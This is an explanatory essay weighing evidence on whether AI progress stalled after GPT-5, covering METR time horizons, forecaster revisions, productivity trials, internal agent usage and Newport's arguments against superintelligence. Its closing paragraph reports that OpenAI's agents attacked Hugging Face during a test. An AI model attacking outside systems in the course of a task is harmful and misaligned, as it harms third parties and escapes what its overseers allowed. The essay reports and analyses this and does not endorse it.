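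The November figure comes from a new suite with much longer tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That rate matches an increase from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours in 15 months. The change of suite makes the comparison rough, but the error is too small to be consistent with a stall.

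Labenz's second figure, 128 hours, is not due until September 2027 and may be less meaningful by then. Cotra, who works at METR, pointed out that long projects can usually be split into parts. Several people cannot usefully share the debugging of one fault, but a month of programming often consists of several shorter jobs. An AI system that handles 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects, or it might fail to divide them up. Naam (2026) also disputes how far METR's figures apply outside its task suite, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they far exceed the task lengths AI manages in OpenAI's and Google's own work.

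### Why forecasters moved their dates back, then forward

Some well-informed people responded to GPT-5 by expecting powerful AI later, which seems odd if GPT-5 was on trend. Ryan Greenblatt gave the clearest account of the reasoning in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 at about 25%, and after GPT-5 he lowered it to about 15%. His estimate for 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%.

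Greenblatt had thought it plausible that scaled-up reinforcement learning would produce a jump, perhaps to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but it did not. Progress that exactly matches the trend can still rule out the fastest scenarios, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there was a 25% chance of a jump, and that automation by 2029 was 55% likely with a jump and 15% likely without one. The overall chance was then 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 25%. Once the jump fails to appear, the chance drops to 15%.

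Labenz reported the same explanation from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter. As Labenz put it in The Cognitive Revolution, powerful AI in 2027 now seemed less likely, but 2030 seemed no less likely and perhaps slightly more. Labenz kept his own range, from 2027, the date he associated with Anthropic's chief executive, to 2030, the date he associated with Google DeepMind's. These forecasts don't support Newport's view that the trend was over. The forecasters still expected it to continue, and had given up only on a breakthrough that Newport never expected.

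Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He gave a 25% chance that models would do month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, much closer to the rate he had thought unlikely.

Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had underestimated it the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Most forecasters on one panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach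 three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, and the best score was 94% by September. Todd attributed this partly to not knowing whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. He had assumed a rate between the old one and the new one, but the faster pace continued.

The most aggressive published scenario, AI 2027, did predict faster progress than occurred in 2025. Written by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, it has AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%.

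In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the same forecasters (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%. Their biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had interviewed staff and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast.

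GPT-5 came out during that baseline period, so METR was reporting that progress had doubled from the pace Newport had taken for a stall. But outsiders cannot check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) conceded that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result and had already moved to earlier dates. Greenblatt, by his account, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

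### What the larger model bought

Newport and Labenz agreed that GPT-5's gains came from post-training. Newport compared post-training to tuning a car and inferred that it could not replace pretraining. Labenz thought OpenAI had simply found post-training to be a cheaper way to improve its models.

Labenz argued that bigger models were still learning more, as expected from the scaling laws. His evidence was GPT-4.5, the much larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025 and later withdrew. He compared it with o3 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that a model has to recall because it cannot reason its way to them. He put o3 at about 50% and GPT-4.5 at about 65%, so the larger model had gained nearly a third of the facts that o3 lacked.

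But gaining knowledge this way was expensive. GPT-4.5 cost more than ten times as much to use as GPT-5, and users could often get the same benefit by giving a smaller model the relevant documents. Labenz thought OpenAI had compared the returns and put its computing power into post-training. He added that nobody had yet seen GPT-4.5 with GPT-5's post-training, so its full value remained unknown. One trivia test is weak evidence for a general claim, but it does count against Newport's statement that scaling had "stopped working across the board".

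Labenz and Greenblatt described GPT-5's scale differently, but they can both be right. Labenz said it was generally understood not to be "a scale up" from GPT-4o and o3, since it did no better on SimpleQA. Greenblatt listed it among several training runs "much bigger than GPT-4", but he was comparing it with the 2023 model, and a training run includes reinforcement learning, which can use a great deal of computing power without making the model larger. He too thought GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, though they stressed their uncertainty.

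### Algorithms, and AI that works on them

Models could also improve in ways other than post-training. In March 2025 Todd had argued that four things would keep driving progress through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. As of October 2026, he thought all four were still driving progress.

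Pretraining can also improve without a larger model. Algorithmic progress covers any method that gets more ability out of the same computing power, including better model designs, better selection of text and better ways to pretrain. A company that improves its pretraining methods can get from a modest run what once took a much larger one. So pretraining could still have been producing gains even if, as Newport observed, size was no longer their main source.

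Reinforcement learning clearly contributed. *METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, attributes the faster growth in time horizons to it. The article predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing power and companies can no longer increase it so quickly. When the article appeared, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is the same rate, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

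By then, AI itself had become another source of gains. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration METR saw at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took that to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributed part of the rest to progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. Davidson also noted that a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold back further acceleration, though it had not prevented this one.

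Newport was therefore largely right that companies got less than they had hoped from making models bigger and turned to other methods. But it did not follow that progress would be gradual. That conclusion also assumed that those methods would yield less than scaling had, and by METR's measure they yielded at least as much.

His suspicion that the gains were narrow has held up better. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. In one test, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

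## Whether better test scores meant more useful AI

In the New Yorker essay, Gary Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024, even though the newer models did better on benchmarks. This was his impression, not a survey result. But higher scores cannot refute it, because a model can do much better on tests without being much more useful to the people who pay for it. The evidence has to come from people's work.

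### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR had published the best experiment on the subject a month earlier. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

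Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been slight, but a saving as large as the programmers reported is very unlikely. Screen recordings showed them spending less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions.

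Labenz objected that the programmers worked on large, mature codebases, that the models were already old, and that the participants had little practice with the tool. The paper supports the first objection. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the participants had worked on theirs for about five years, so they often had knowledge of the code that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues listed both facts among the likely causes of their result and warned against applying it to other kinds of programming.

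The objection that participants lacked practice is weaker. More than half had never used Cursor, but nearly all had used chatbots, and the slowdown did not clearly shrink over their first few dozen hours with the editor. The models were among the best available when the trial began, so their age does not undermine the result for early-2025 AI, though it is a good reason to run the trial again.

METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI affects programmers' speed, from a second trial that METR began in August 2025 and described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The intervals around both estimates included a small slowdown.

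The second trial probably understates the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year before, but that its data could not show by how much.

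Marcus's remark was about whether AI was getting more useful, and the second trial, despite its faults, is evidence against him. The first trial measured usefulness at only one moment, but it does support the wider suspicion of test scores. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects on its own. The code passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to use without changes.

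### The "95% of pilots fail" report

Soon after GPT-5 came out, newspapers reported a finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that 95% of companies' AI pilots had failed. The finding came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT's NANDA project that drew on interviews at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of some 300 publicly announced AI projects. The researchers counted a tool as successful if it got past the pilot stage and had a measurable effect on the business.

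The headline does not match the figures well. The 5% refers to specialized tools built into a company's own processes. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use, so the failure rate among organizations that ran a pilot was 75%. Many more organizations, nearly 40%, reported deploying a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Employees at more than 90% of the companies also used personal AI accounts for work, often without official approval.

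Most of this concerns adoption. A pilot can fail because the tool does not fit existing software, or because nobody changes how they work, and a more capable model would not fix either problem. One complaint in the report, that the tools did not remember corrections or learn how a particular company worked, does concern ability. Tests made of short, separate tasks would miss this weakness. But the report covers only one period and has no earlier survey for comparison, so it cannot show whether newer models were doing better.

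### Sales and jobs

Newport's essay also included a forecast from the technology commentator Ed Zitron, who told him that AI was a $50 billion market, not a trillion-dollar one. Marcus agreed, adding that it might reach $100 billion.

In The Cognitive Revolution, by contrast, Labenz counted revenue growth across the industry among his signs that progress was on trend. Investors were also optimistic, and by November 2026 Anthropic had gone public in a blockbuster offering, Newsroom America reports. But investors pay for the profits they expect later, so the offering does not show whether sales had passed the sceptics' figures.

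Labenz forecast that effects on the labour market would be "undeniable" by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI would disrupt accounting most, because people buy only as much accounting as they have to. He thought software companies might keep their programmers for a while and use AI to produce far more.

His deadline has not arrived. The best-known evidence of lost jobs so far concerns beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 workers in Denmark and found practically no effect on pay or hours.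 The two results are compatible, because companies can hire fewer beginners without much changing the average worker's pay. Both studies used data from before the models of 2026, so they offer little evidence about the effects of those models.

Neither result contradicts Newport's view that AI might not massively disrupt the job market. But businesses can be slow to use abilities that models already have, so small effects on jobs do not show that the models have stopped improving.

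### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies are the customers least likely to be slow to adopt AI, because their researchers know the tools, have the newest models and can spend heavily on them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures on how its own staff use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

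By that account the agents are very useful, but OpenAI sells them and the trade was hypothetical. Ramez Naam drew on the same report to argue that benchmark trends overstate what agents can do in real research.

Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. METR has not measured the newest models on all such work, so he used estimates that convert a model's ECI score, a composite of many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. For the models OpenAI was using, the estimate was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's own data. For Google, it was 41 times the horizon drawn from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The same method put the best model of 1 September at 26.7 hours, which Naam said was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

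The 80% standard explains much of the apparent conflict between the twelve-minute figure and agents that people would trade colleagues for. OpenAI reported success rates for tasks in two bands of estimated human working time, which is enough to roughly fit METR's curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The fit below places the tasks in each band at the band's logarithmic midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

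| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which agrees with Naam's statement that it grew far more slowly than the forecasts. Agents completed many more long tasks but still failed a good share of short ones. Each curve is based on only two points, so the 80% figures are an extrapolation and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents over the period, so some of the improvement may come from better task selection rather than better models.

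Even at a 50% success rate, the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents performed about as well on real research as GPT-5 had on METR's benchmark in August 2025. If the two measures were comparable, performance on real research would lag the benchmark by more than a year.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, its two-hour tasks would take METR's newcomers longer, and the real gap is smaller than it looks. METR had also warned that horizons across all economically valuable work would differ by several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 33 is only about one and a half. The gap does contradict the reading of METR's chart as a forecast for every kind of work, but METR had advised against reading it that way.

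Naam's essay lists three objections from critics: ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and some of the tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a lot at the 80% standard. If one task in ten were impossible, perhaps because the researcher's idea was wrong, a model would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five were impossible, it would need to succeed on all the others. METR's tasks all have solutions, so this problem doesn't affect its horizons.

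Anthropic has published less detail, as Naam complained. The Rundown AI reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings. The estimate measures Claude's share of the work rather than its success rate, so it can't show whether Anthropic's agents would do better than OpenAI's on Naam's test.

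Usefulness also varied with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second task is ordinary programming, which models do very well in tests, so the difference in usefulness is not only between programming and other work.

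### Research without an answer key

Work whose quality no computer can check is the harder problem for Labenz. An evaluation project called CRUX tested AI agents on open-ended research by giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to judge the results. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) summarizes both rounds of the test in *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究*. In the first, the agents had six days and managed the engineering but made little progress on the research questions.

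CRUX repeated the test in October with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, giving each agent seven days and $10,000 of model use, plus resources for experiments. The agents designed better experiments this time, and GPT-6 Astra managed its resources better, but the authors still rated both papers as rejections. The agents struggled to respond to criticism, drop approaches that were not working, and explain what their research contributed.

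Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges may have been harsher because they knew AI had written them. Many human papers also get rejected. But the models also did poorly in METR's November tests. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The AI proofs of 2026 don't contradict this, because mathematics is the field where a computer can check an answer most completely.

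The division has exceptions. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement and about "AI slop", and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the models in ideas. These interviews come from a single company, but they describe progress on the kind of work where CRUX found the least.

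### Newport's position in late 2026

By September 2026 Newport was arguing about a different question, whether AI could become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. On 8 September an Anthropic engineer resigned, accusing AI companies of racing towards superintelligence. Some of the engineer's former colleagues agreed publicly that AI might kill everyone. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published the next day, Newport (2026) replied that agents built on language models could not become superintelligent on their own. He wrote that their abilities are "more jagged and limited" than readers of company press releases might think. He also noted that millions of software developers use such agents every day.

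Newport went further on 10 September, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models would not be nearly enough. The companies hope that models will design better versions of themselves, which he dismissed as an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. He thought useful products could still produce "a steadily advancing AI industry" if the companies gave up chasing superintelligence.

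Newport gave fuller reasons in IEEE Spectrum on 19 November. According to 林, he argued that self-improvement could run short of training data, scientific breakthroughs or computing power, and cited the CRUX tests. He expected AI to keep improving at particular tasks. At a Georgetown event ten days earlier, he had suggested that a future intelligent system might consist of several AIs, each built for a different kind of task. Helen Toner, who heads the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied that many agents working together might themselves be a kind of superintelligence.

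In 2025 Newport claimed that language models would improve gradually over the next few years. His 2026 argument was about where they can lead, not how fast they improve. In his view, a model could prove famous theorems and finish week-long programming jobs and still be many inventions short of superintelligence. Rapid progress does not refute this, so Labenz's 2025 reply does not address the newer argument.

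Newport's treatment of self-improvement is the weakest part of the new position. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so models already help to build their successors, regardless of what futurists said in the 1960s. This does not show that the process will end in superintelligence, and the CRUX results give some reason to think that models' poor research judgement could hold it back.

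His practical advice also changed. In 2025 he saw slower progress as a reprieve that gave governments time to prepare, but a year later he wanted them to intervene. That summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test, and he blamed reckless experiments for the attacks. He now argued that even limited systems could do serious damage if companies gave them hacking tools and left them unsupervised for days.
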